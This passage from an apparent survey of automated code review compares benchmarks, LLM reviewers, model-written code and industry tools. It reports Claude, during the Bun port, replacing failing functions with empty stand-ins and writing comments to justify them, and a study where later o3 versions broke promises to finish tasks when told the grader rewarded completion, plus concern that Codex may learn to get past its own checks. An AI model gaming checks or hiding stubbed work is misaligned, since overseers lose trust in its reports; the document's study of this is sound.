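In *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation*, Haider, Mostofa and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with five later Llama models. On 5,000 of CodeReviewer's test examples, CodeReviewer's comments scored 4.28 BLEU. The Llama models' scores ranged from 4.54, for a model with 3 billion parameters, to 5.58, for Code Llama, a model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in code. Two newer general models, each with 8 billion parameters, scored slightly lower than Code Llama.

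The researchers also prompted three commercial models without fine-tuning them, including five past reviews of similar code in each prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 8.13, almost twice CodeReviewer's score. But each model wrote five comments per example, and they kept the one with the highest BLEU. A working tool couldn't do this, because calculating BLEU requires the reviewer's comment. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, scored lowest, at 6.92.

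The difference was much larger in ratings by eight professional developers than in BLEU scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the developers rated the relevance of Code Llama's comments 3.45 and CodeReviewer's 1.34. CodeReviewer's creators had reported 3.20 for it, but they used a scale from 1 to 5 and changes picked for their quality, so these ratings are only useful for comparing models within one study.

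A fluent comment can also be wrong. In one of Haider and colleagues' examples, a JavaScript program splits text using a pattern that starts with `(?=`. GPT-4o recommended a "non-capturing group", written `(?:`, to make the program faster. The original pattern already captures nothing, and GPT-4o's version would make the program delete the characters that match the pattern at each split. The reviewer had only asked whether the change was related to linting.

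In a 2024 study, Tufano and colleagues compared ChatGPT with T5, CodeReviewer and CommentFinder. They pasted 150 pieces of code into ChatGPT with a one-sentence request for a review, and another 100 with a reviewer's comment to implement. Two of the researchers judged each answer by hand. ChatGPT was competitive at revising code but struggled to make the same point as the human reviewer.

The sample favoured the specialised systems. Half of the examples for each system were cases it had got right, so its success rate was 50% by design. T5's real success rate for comments was about 5%. ChatGPT also got no credit for finding a real problem that the reviewer hadn't mentioned.

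*Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT in Automated Code Refinement* (2023) also found that ChatGPT revised code better than CodeReviewer, testing both on more recent reviews and on programming languages missing from CodeReviewer's dataset. The researchers read 150 of the cases and concluded that the main cause of the gap was a difference in how well the models understood the review and the code.

Yet size is not enough even for revision. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Engineering for Large Language Models-based Code Review Automation* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with and without fine-tuning on review data. Fine-tuning left the model the same size but raised the share of exact matches by 64% to 1,100%, depending on the dataset. The 1,100% increase was possible only because the starting share was very low, and some of the gain probably came from learning the format and habits of the developers in the data,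 which raises exact-match scores.

### Known bugs instead of old comments

These scores could stay low even if larger models had become far better at finding bugs. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four senior developers check how many known defects a sample of model-written reviews had identified. They then measured how well automatic scores agreed with the developers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.27 for BLEU and up to 0.73 for an LLM that judged whether a review identified a particular defect.

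Recent benchmarks therefore often start from a known problem and check whether the review reports it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* turns reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revises the code according to the generated review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes those tests. Other benchmarks use LLMs to judge the reviews.

The most informative is CRBugBench, from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It has 500 bugs that a human reviewer caught before the project merged the change and 500 that reviewers missed and somebody fixed later, all from 98 open-source projects in five languages. A program traced each missed bug to the pull request that had last touched the lines the fix changed. This can pick the wrong pull request, such as one that only reformatted the lines, so the researchers used an LLM to remove doubtful cases.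 They checked 40 bugs from the final pipeline by hand and found that 37 were valid.

The reviewing agent receives the whole project as it was at the time, along with the change and its description. It is not told that there is a bug. It can search the project and run code, but its internet access is restricted. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three LLM judges vote on whether each one matches the known bug.

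The table shows how often one of the first five findings did. Most of the code is presumably human-written, although the pull requests date from 2015 to 2026 and some of the latest probably contain AI-written code.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught | Bugs that reviewers missed | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |
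| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |

On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. But Opus 5 also reported almost three times as many findings, and if only the first finding counts, the improvement is from 36% to 42%. Much of the progress therefore came from reporting more findings, and CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the extra ones were false alarms.

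Size made surprisingly little difference within one generation of models. GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol but was less than two percentage points behind it. Luna processed about twice as much text per review, which may have made up for its size. When Yang and colleagues raised Luna's reasoning effort from lowest to highest, its detection rate rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. "A more powerful model" now refers to several things besides the number of parameters, including how long the model works on a review.

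They also report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that humans and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%. The sample contains equal numbers of caught and missed bugs by design, so the 50% doesn't measure how good the reviewers were. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

Models may also have seen the fixes to these public bugs in training, so the researchers built 800 more tasks from two private projects at a large company. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on these tasks. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the public ones. This made them harder to find, but it accounted for just a fifth of the gap. Unfamiliar business rules and remembered fixes could each explain some of the rest. Remembered fixes can't explain all of the progress, though, because newer models also did better than older ones on the private code.

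### What goes wrong with the whole project available

Unlike CodeReviewer, the newer agents can open other files. Even when they miss a bug, they usually open the file that contains it. Yang and colleagues found that, across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

Some of the failures resemble those of human reviewers. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition did not do what its author intended. Every model approved it because it was described as working in both the code comment and the summary of the change. Agents spent three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

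Giving a model more context can make its reviews worse. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested models on 350 pull requests with three amounts of context. When the prompt included the contents of the changed files, the models found fewer of the problems that depended on context. The benchmark's developers attribute this to the model's attention being spread too thinly. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that the effect of context depends on the model, the programming language and whether the model works as an agent. An agent that opens files when it needs them may avoid some of the harm from extra context.

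### Are the other findings false alarms?

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from Python projects, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. They tested nine systems on 174 of these pull requests and measured how often each system found the known bug and what share of its comments were useful. They counted a comment as useful if it identified the known bug or made another valid suggestion.

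The best systems found only about a third of the bugs, compared with 71.9% on CRBugBench. The rate is lower here mainly because the models were older and human reviewers had missed all the bugs. GPT-5 mini was tested on both. It found 33.7% of the bugs here, when it could criticise and revise its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed on CRBugBench. The setups differ, so the close match is partly luck.

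GPT-5.2 found no more bugs than the smaller GPT-5 mini, at 33.0%, but the useful share of its comments was 17 percentage points higher. The benefit of the stronger model here was less noise. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by whether its comments were sensible would probably overestimate how many bugs it finds.

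Usefulness is hard to judge, however. Pereira and colleagues compared one of the three LLM judges with three developers, and it matched the developers' majority verdict on 72% of 60 comments. The three LLM judges also differed in how leniently they rated comments, so the ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages.

Zheng and colleagues instead scored models against every issue human reviewers had raised, including naming and documentation, in 2,269 pull requests that went through several rounds of review. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average F1, at 55%, with a precision of 58% and a recall of 63%. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 62% and a recall of 56%. The models also received the earlier discussion, which already named some of the defects, so their recall is probably inflated.

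The precision figures are probably too low, because a real problem that no reviewer had mentioned counted as a false alarm. *AACR-Bench* gives an idea of the size of this effect. It used AI to look for further problems in pull requests and had experts check them, which increased the number of known issues by 285%. The original comments therefore covered only about 26% of the final list, so a reviewer who reported exactly the issues on that list would have a precision of about 26% if only the original comments counted.

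Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found an even larger gap when they had agents search entire projects for bugs. They compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects had fixed over 18 months. Less than 9% of the findings matched one of these bugs, but human and LLM evaluators judged 85% of the findings valid, so most of the unmatched ones were not hallucinations. Different agents found similar kinds of bugs, which differed from the kinds that maintainers fixed. However, searching a whole project differs from reviewing a change, and a valid bug may not be worth fixing.

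Testing a model on code without known bugs measures false alarms more directly. *Sphinx* includes 250 such examples among its 2,500 to check that a model can leave correct code alone.

### Was Hellendoorn's group wrong about scale?

In 2021, Hellendoorn and colleagues concluded that larger networks would probably not get much better at predicting which hunks reviewers comment on, because reviewers are inconsistent. For that task, the prediction has held up fairly well. LLaMA-Reviewer had 30 times as many parameters as CodeReviewer but a slightly lower F1. In Paina and colleagues' test, stronger models raised recall from 8% to 17% but did not improve precision, so they were no better at identifying the bugs that maintainers would fix. But nobody in these studies repeated the 2021 experiment with a current model on data where only 10% of hunks have comments.

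The pessimism looks wrong when it comes to finding bugs. The best model on CRBugBench found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and almost two-thirds of the bugs they had missed. A system that only imitated those reviewers would not be expected to report the missed bugs. Comments about bugs therefore seem fairly predictable, and the randomness that worried Hellendoorn and colleagues may lie mostly in comments about naming, style and design.

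Neither Yang and colleagues nor Pereira and colleagues tested CodeReviewer on the same bugs, though the comparison would be useful. CodeReviewer processes one hunk at a time, so anyone running that test would first have to decide how to combine its comments on a large pull request.

OpenAI's experiments partly answer this question. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same pretrained model, and even ChatGPT, without the critic training, caught more inserted bugs than the contractors. A strong general model therefore provides much of the ability, although the critic training added to it.

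### One bug, three systems

The older systems and the LLM critics also differ in ways unrelated to model size. The table compares CodeReviewer's comment generation with CriticGPT.

| | CodeReviewer | CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One diff hunk | A request and the code that answers it |
| Label | The comment that a reviewer wrote on the hunk | Contractors' rankings of several critiques, mostly of code with a known bug |
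| Training goal | Make the reviewer's words more probable | Get a high score from a model that predicts the rankings |
| Output | One comment | Several quoted passages, each with a comment |
| Measure of success | BLEU, and ratings for information and relevance | Whether the critique includes the known bug, how many false or trivial complaints it makes, and which critique contractors prefer |

As an illustration, suppose the online shop asks a developer to replace the number 50 with a named constant, without changing which orders get free delivery. The constant is set to 50 elsewhere, and the developer submits this change:

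```diff
 def ships_free(total):
     """Orders of 50 euros or more ship free."""
-    return total >= 50
+    return total > FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM
```

An order of exactly 50 euros no longer ships free. The comments below are invented, but they follow from how each system works.

DeepCodeReviewer searches old reviews for code similar to the new line and the lines around it. The closest match might be another comparison with a constant, where a reviewer wrote "Please add a unit test." The network gives this comment a high relevance score, and the developer sees it. The advice is reasonable, because a test with an amount of 50 euros would reveal the bug, but the comment doesn't identify the problem. If a reviewer had once asked "Should this include the limit?" about similar code, DeepCodeReviewer could have found that comment instead.

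CodeReviewer receives both the old and the new line, so its input includes the equals sign that the new line is missing. It writes a comment that a reviewer would probably make, such as "Why did you change this?" or "Should this be `>=`?" The second identifies the bug. But if the reviewer in a training example had asked about the constant's name, training would have made that question more probable and the one about `>=` less probable.

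The critic receives the developer's instructions and the new function. It might write, "An order of exactly 50 euros no longer qualifies, although the description says it should. Use `>=`." It might also add that `total` could be negative, which is a nitpick.

A larger model is more likely to work out that 50 fails the new test and to connect this with the description. The instructions would help a model of any size, because they specify that the behaviour shouldn't change. A model as large as GPT-4 would still learn to write "Why did you change this?" if its training rewarded typical reviewer comments.

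## What changes when the code under review was written by a model?

McAleese and colleagues' second reason for setting the earlier work aside was that CriticGPT mainly reviews code written by LLMs. This matters only if a reviewer that does well on human code does worse, or needs different information, when reviewing a model's code.

### The same reviewer on both kinds of code

The most direct comparison comes from OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues measured how often their reviewer's comments on pull requests led to a change. The rate was 53% when people had written the code and 46% when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written all of it.

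The seven-point gap is small and may have little to do with the quality of the comments, because a developer who loses interest in an agent's pull request can close it without changing anything. The reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex pull requests, but OpenAI gives no matching figure for human ones, so we can't tell which kind of code drew more comments.

A second, more controlled test used issues in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewing model had raised and people had confirmed. The researchers measured how many of these the new reviewer found with different limits on how much text it could generate. It found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and lowering the limit reduced the share more for Codex-written code. This is better evidence that model-written code is harder to review, at least for this reviewer. But the two sets of issues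 may differ in difficulty, because Codex may fix its obvious mistakes before it submits a change and leave only subtle ones.

The skill of the code's author may matter as much as whether the author is human. Jiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of LLM judges varied with which model wrote the code. The judges also scored much lower on the study's benchmark, which used answers from strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, than on older benchmarks with answers from weaker models. Harder problems could explain some of that drop.

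Public data on agents' pull requests is plentiful but less informative. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Its curated subset has 33,596 pull requests, about two-thirds of them from Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests in the more popular projects were merged. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of bug fixes by the four agents other than Codex were rejected.

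Neither figure comes with the rate for human pull requests in the same projects. Projects also reject changes for reasons unrelated to the code, which was already a problem with SimAST-GCN's labels.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares agents with people in the same projects. Developers later reverted 1.1% of the commits (saved sets of changes) made by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1.6% of those made by people. Words associated with fixing bugs appeared in 55% of Claude Code's commits and 42% of human commits. This difference probably reflects which jobs people give to agents, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the agents introduce.

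### Do models make different mistakes?

Dou, Jia and colleagues gave seven models about 1,000 programming problems in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024). The models solved 42% on average. Most of the failures were functional bugs, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, and syntax errors were the rarest type. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) also found that functional bugs are the most common type. But both studies classified only bugs in models' code, and functional bugs are presumably common in people's code too.

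Programming exercises also differ from real projects. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for mistakes that developers had blamed on AI. They found 230 commits with messages like "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot", 453 exchanges in shared ChatGPT conversations where the model had made a visible mistake, and 185 relevant passages in interviews with 20 developers and researchers. They sorted these into 87 types of issue, 50 of which were missing from five earlier classifications.

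Some of the mistakes would be strange for a person to make. When Copilot updated a script to a new version of the security library OpenSSL, it got the version number right but invented the checksum that the script uses to verify the download. The script would have rejected the correct file. Nearly 70 cases involved functions or attributes that don't exist. Models also rewrote code that the project already contained, and a reviewer who receives only a diff can't notice this duplication.

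Other mistakes are ones human programmers also make. In 44 cases the model's code didn't handle an unusual input, such as a missing value, which is the same kind of mistake as the shop's division by zero. Eight of the 20 interviewees thought many AI faults resemble human ones, though nearly all had also seen faults specific to AI. Tufano and colleagues had no matching sample of human mistakes, so they can't say which types are more common in AI code.

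In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared human-written and model-written code directly. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had three models write each function again from its description and its first line, which names the inputs. They then ran static analysis tools on every version. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

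| Functions with at least one warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55.5% | 38.8% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defects | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| C, defects | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

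For defects, the models differ more from each other than from people. The models' Python and Java code is less secure than human code, but this isn't clearly true in C, where human code had more of the severe memory problems. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so similar rates of problems per function can mean higher rates per line.

The types of warning differed more clearly. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code were for using parts of an object that its author meant to keep internal. The most typical fault in the models' code was accepting an input and never using it. In C, this happened 17,435 times in human code and 87,606 times in DeepSeek-Coder's.

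The set-up probably exaggerates this difference. The human author could see the rest of the project and knew what each input was for, while the model received only a description and a list of inputs. The models are also old; the OpenAI model for Python and Java was GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, chosen because they tend to cause problems, and got defect warnings on about two-thirds of them.

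*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in LLM solutions to programming problems than in the human solutions it compared them with. Whether model-written code has more bugs than human-written code depends on the model, the people and the task.

Model-written code differs from human-written code, but the differences don't seem large enough to require an entirely new kind of reviewer. The training data for a network trained on human reviews would have included plenty of missing checks for empty lists. It would have included few invented functions or checksums, but a compiler or a trial run catches many of those inventions before review.

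### A prompt instead of an author

A reviewer who doesn't understand a colleague's change can ask the colleague, who can usually answer from memory. When a model wrote the code, the reviewer may have the prompt to consult instead.

The prompt can be very useful, as in the free-delivery example. Trębacz and colleagues point out that automatic checks during training can use information about the task. But a reviewer of ordinary pull requests often has to guess what the developer wanted.

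But the mistake can come from the prompt. Tufano and colleagues identified a cause for 186 of the issues they collected. The prompt was the cause of 70 of these (38%), usually because it was incomplete (43 cases) or ambiguous (24). Comparing the code with the prompt won't reveal such a mistake. If the shop's developer asks for "the average rating of each product", the prompt doesn't specify what to show for unrated products. A human author might remember that the shop's owner wanted the label "no reviews yet".

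The comparison does help when the model didn't follow its instructions, which happened in 24 of the 186 cases. But the reviewer may need more than the last prompt. In one conversation, a developer asked ChatGPT to add a method that fills in default values, which it did correctly. He then asked it to cover more types of data, and the new version no longer had the method. A reviewer who saw only the second request would have had no reason to expect the method to be there.

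LLM reviewers don't always make good use of requirements either. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that LLMs systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Three other models reviewed them with and without the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points for the two weaker reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest, GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and they may well be noise, but they give no sign that the request helped much.

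The reviewer can no longer get the author's actual reason for a puzzling line. A new session of the same model can suggest a reason, but it has to infer it from the code, as any other reader would. A saved log of the original session would be better evidence. *AIDev* (2026) notes that not all agents supported acting on review comments, so some couldn't respond to the reviewer at all.

### Who checks a million new lines?

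Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. The finished change added just over a million lines, so to read them all in those 11 days he would have had to read about 3,800 lines an hour, 24 hours a day.

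He divided the checking between Claude, the compiler, a set of tests and himself:

1. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies ran in separate sessions without the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
2. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude fixed in the same way.
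3. Bun's existing tests ran on the new version. They are written in TypeScript, a third language, so they did not need translating. They make more than a million individual checks, and Sumner merged the change only after they all passed on every platform.
4. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old. Much of his own review, however, consisted of checking that the reviewing copies were catching differences between the two.

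The reviewers caught some serious bugs. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would need it a moment later, then released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible. At another point, when functions didn't compile, Claude started replacing them with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

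Users and developers have since found 19 new bugs, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's `assert` always runs the code inside its parentheses, but the Rust compiler removes `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from the released program. One `debug_assert!` contained a necessary step, so a feature worked in test versions and broke in the released one. A reviewer comparing the two files line by line could easily miss this.

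Nineteen known bugs is a small number for a million lines. But translated code is about the easiest kind to check, because the old program defines what the new one should do. A new feature has no such reference and rarely comes with a million existing checks. Sumner also doesn't say how many bugs the reviewers found compared with the compiler and the tests, so it's hard to know how much the reviews contributed.

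Most agents' changes are far smaller than this. In a small sample in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the median commit added 52 lines for the agent OpenHands and 28 for humans in the same projects. Even so, people seem to be handing much of the reviewing to automated tools. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

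### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A model that reviews its own code might judge it too leniently, or it might lack the knowledge to find the errors. The evidence on the first problem is better.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When a model rated its patch in a new session, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the patch in the same response, the AUC fell to 0.89, meaning it ranked a broken patch above a working one about 11% of the time instead of 1%. When it rated the patch in the next turn of the conversation, the AUC was 0.92.

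The drop came mainly from the models rating broken patches higher. Letting them reason longer did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the problem seems to come from the conversation rather than from knowing who wrote the code. This is encouraging, because starting a new session is easy. Sumner's reviewers worked in new sessions.

Other experiments found that models show little favouritism towards their own code when they judge it by itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models judged whether Java methods were correct. Four of the five most reliable judges didn't overrate their own code more than other models' code. GPT-4 did, but the effect was negligible.

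*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested which of two solutions a model would pick without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution 64% of the time. Claude tended to pick whichever solution had a written description, and it showed no significant preference for its own code after the researchers removed such surface differences.

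There is some evidence that LLM judges are biased against human-written code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a finding by Crupi and colleagues that these judges underestimate the correctness of human-written Java and Python. A reviewer with this bias would raise more false alarms on human-written code, which could make its comments on model-written code look better by comparison.

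Missing knowledge is harder to test. If a model has learned something false about a library, a new session won't help. A different model might, and Song's experiment gives some support for this. Two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete, and Song had to discard one set. More importantly, the errors were planted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it made itself.

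Song also measured how much two reviews overlapped, by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap was 52% for two reviews by the same model and between 37% and 46% for reviews by different models. Different models therefore missed somewhat different errors, but they still missed many of the same ones. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 LLMs, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar errors. If this is also true of code, a second model will become a less useful check as models improve.

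OpenAI's reviewer found fewer of the known issues in code written by Codex, the company's coding agent. Both use the same underlying model, so the reviewer could be missing the kinds of bugs that Codex tends to introduce. Subtler bugs in Codex's code would explain the result equally well. Giving the same code to an equally strong model from another company would help separate the two explanations.

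### When the critic's verdict becomes a reward

When a model wrote the code, a critic's scores can be used to train that model. Training then reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not the code gets better. DeepCodeReviewer's comments went to human authors, who learn what their reviewers like but are not optimized against a reviewer's score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied the general form of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while the other copy's said that it rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise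 and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in coding style. When the documents said that users wanted one style and the grader another, later versions followed the grader's preference more, on average across 14 coding tests.

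They did not study code critics, and the strength of the effect varied between tests, but a critic could cause the same problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* mentions an LLM judge that required unnecessary error handling. A model trained on that judge's scores would probably learn to add needless checks, and its scores would rise even if the number of bugs stayed the same. Rewards based on tests, as in CTRL, are harder to influence through style, though a model can still exploit gaps in the tests.

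Trębacz and colleagues worry about this too. They warn that a coding model could learn overly cautious or stylised ways of writing that please the checker used in training, and that these could make later reviews less useful. This is one reason why they train the reviewer for developers separately. They want that reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

*P*(correct) · *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) · *C*(false alarm)

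where *P* stands for a probability and *C* for a cost. Suppose a real bug would cost a developer 60 minutes later, reading the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. In training, no person has to read the comment. If checking costs nothing and a false alarm costs the equivalent of 2 minutes, the threshold falls to about 3%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI accepts an oversensitive checker in training.

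Separate training doesn't remove the risk, because the writer and the reviewer still share a model. OpenAI says it has no clean way to measure whether Codex is learning to get past its own checks. It tracks how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in pull requests from Codex and from humans, and so far considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. If that rate fell for Codex's code, the cause could be fewer bugs or bugs that the reviewer no longer recognises. To tell which, OpenAI would have to look at bugs found after the code is in use.

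## Do automated reviewers help working developers?

A comment that identifies a bug helps only if the developer reads it, believes it and fixes the code. Since 2022, several companies have built automated reviewers into their daily work and published the results. The best evidence comes from Google and Meta, which compared randomly chosen groups with and without a tool. Most of the other evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, surveys and counts of how often developers acted on a comment.

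### Two task-specific models at Google

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a T5 model that checks code against Google's written guidelines. Human reviewers at Google often link to a guideline when they ask for a change, and these links became the training labels. The model receives a source file and outputs a position in the file and the address of the guideline violated there, or nothing. A stored summary of the guideline then serves as the comment. Because the model doesn't have to imitate reviewers' wording, it avoids much of the noise in ordinary review comments.

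About 800,000 of the more than 3 billion training examples were of this kind. The others covered tasks such as renaming variables and repairing code that doesn't compile.

The model gives each prediction a confidence score. Google at first showed only predictions above 0.98, to protect developers' trust. But the researchers read several hundred results and found that about 80% of the predictions below this threshold were also correct. Setting a separate threshold for each programming language didn't solve the problem, because the model was more confident about some guidelines than others, whether or not it was right. So they used past reviews to set a threshold for each guideline.

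Volunteers who tried AutoCommenter rated only 54% of the comments they gave feedback on as useful. Fifteen other developers then reviewed about 370 of these comments and found clear patterns in the bad ones. Some asked for a missing full stop, and others linked to a dense page without making clear which part applied. The researchers switched off 22 guidelines and rewrote many of the summaries, which raised the share of useful comments to their target of 80%. But developers rate only about 10% of the comments in the review tool, so the 80% may not hold for the rest.

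*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's other system, which does code refinement. A related model receives a file with a human reviewer's comment inserted and suggests an edit. Training only on comments that the code's author had answered with a plain "Done." raised recall by more than 20%. This was an easy way to filter out questions and disputes. Doubling the model's size raised recall by 25%, but increasing it further brought no more improvement.

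The researchers set the confidence threshold to reach a target precision on past reviews, counting only exact matches as correct. Their first target was 70%, which early users found too cautious. Users accepted the suggestions just as readily when the target was 50%. A later version let reviewers reject an edit before the author saw it, so the researchers could lower the target to 40%.

| Share of all reviewers' comments | First version | With reviewer preview |
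|---|---|---|
| Received a suggested edit | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| Reviewer let the edit through | – | 33.1% |
| Author applied the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The preview probably isn't the only reason for the improvement, because the later version also displayed edits without requiring a click. Some failures needed handwritten rules. For example, the model sometimes responded to a comment by adding a note in the code to fix the problem later, instead of fixing it.

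### Generate first, then discard

LLM reviewers usually work in a similar way, with one model producing many possible comments and other programs removing the bad ones. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-CR*, describe the version used at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok:

1. A program splits the change into hunks and adds the surrounding function where it is short enough.
2. A fine-tuned LLM checks each hunk against 219 review rules and lists possible problems.
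3. Another fine-tuned LLM decides whether to keep each comment.
4. A program groups similar comments and keeps one from each group.

The check in step 3 is necessary because the LLM in step 2 flags problems that don't exist. In one case, it generated a request for a developer to remove an underscore from the name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which doesn't contain one.

ByteDance may also drop a whole rule if developers rarely change the code in response to its comments, even when those comments are usually right. One developer disliked a comment objecting to an unexplained "100" in the code, although the comment was correct under the company's standards.

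Sun and colleagues tested the system on 1,397 pieces of code, 767 of which had a known problem. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Type of problem | Known problems | Found before the filter | False alarms before | Found after | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 767 | 349 | 263 | 305 | 160 |
| Code defects | 302 | 132 | 113 | 102 | 46 |
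| Maintainability | 383 | 179 | 129 | 166 | 95 |

The filter removed 103 false alarms but also 44 correct comments, 30 of which were about defects. It discarded 23% of the correct comments about defects and only 7% of those about maintainability, perhaps because a defect is harder to confirm from a short piece of code. A filter like this can make a reviewer more trustworthy, but it can also shift the reviewer's comments towards minor issues.

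Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, filters its automated reviewer's comments twice. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without fine-tuning, writes comments from a prompt containing the change, its description, the related task and the company's review guidelines. GPT-4o mini then checks that each comment fits the change, and a small classifier removes comments unlikely to lead to a revision. Atlassian trained the classifier on more than 50,000 of the tool's earlier comments, each labelled by whether the author had changed the code. This classifier is a sensible way to remove vague remarks, but it could also bias the tool towards requests that are easy to carry out.

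### What a threshold costs

OpenAI's formula for when a comment is worth making, described in the last section, counts the time each false alarm wastes. False alarms also make developers less likely to read the next comment. Sun and colleagues found that developers who received too many comments tended to ignore all of them.

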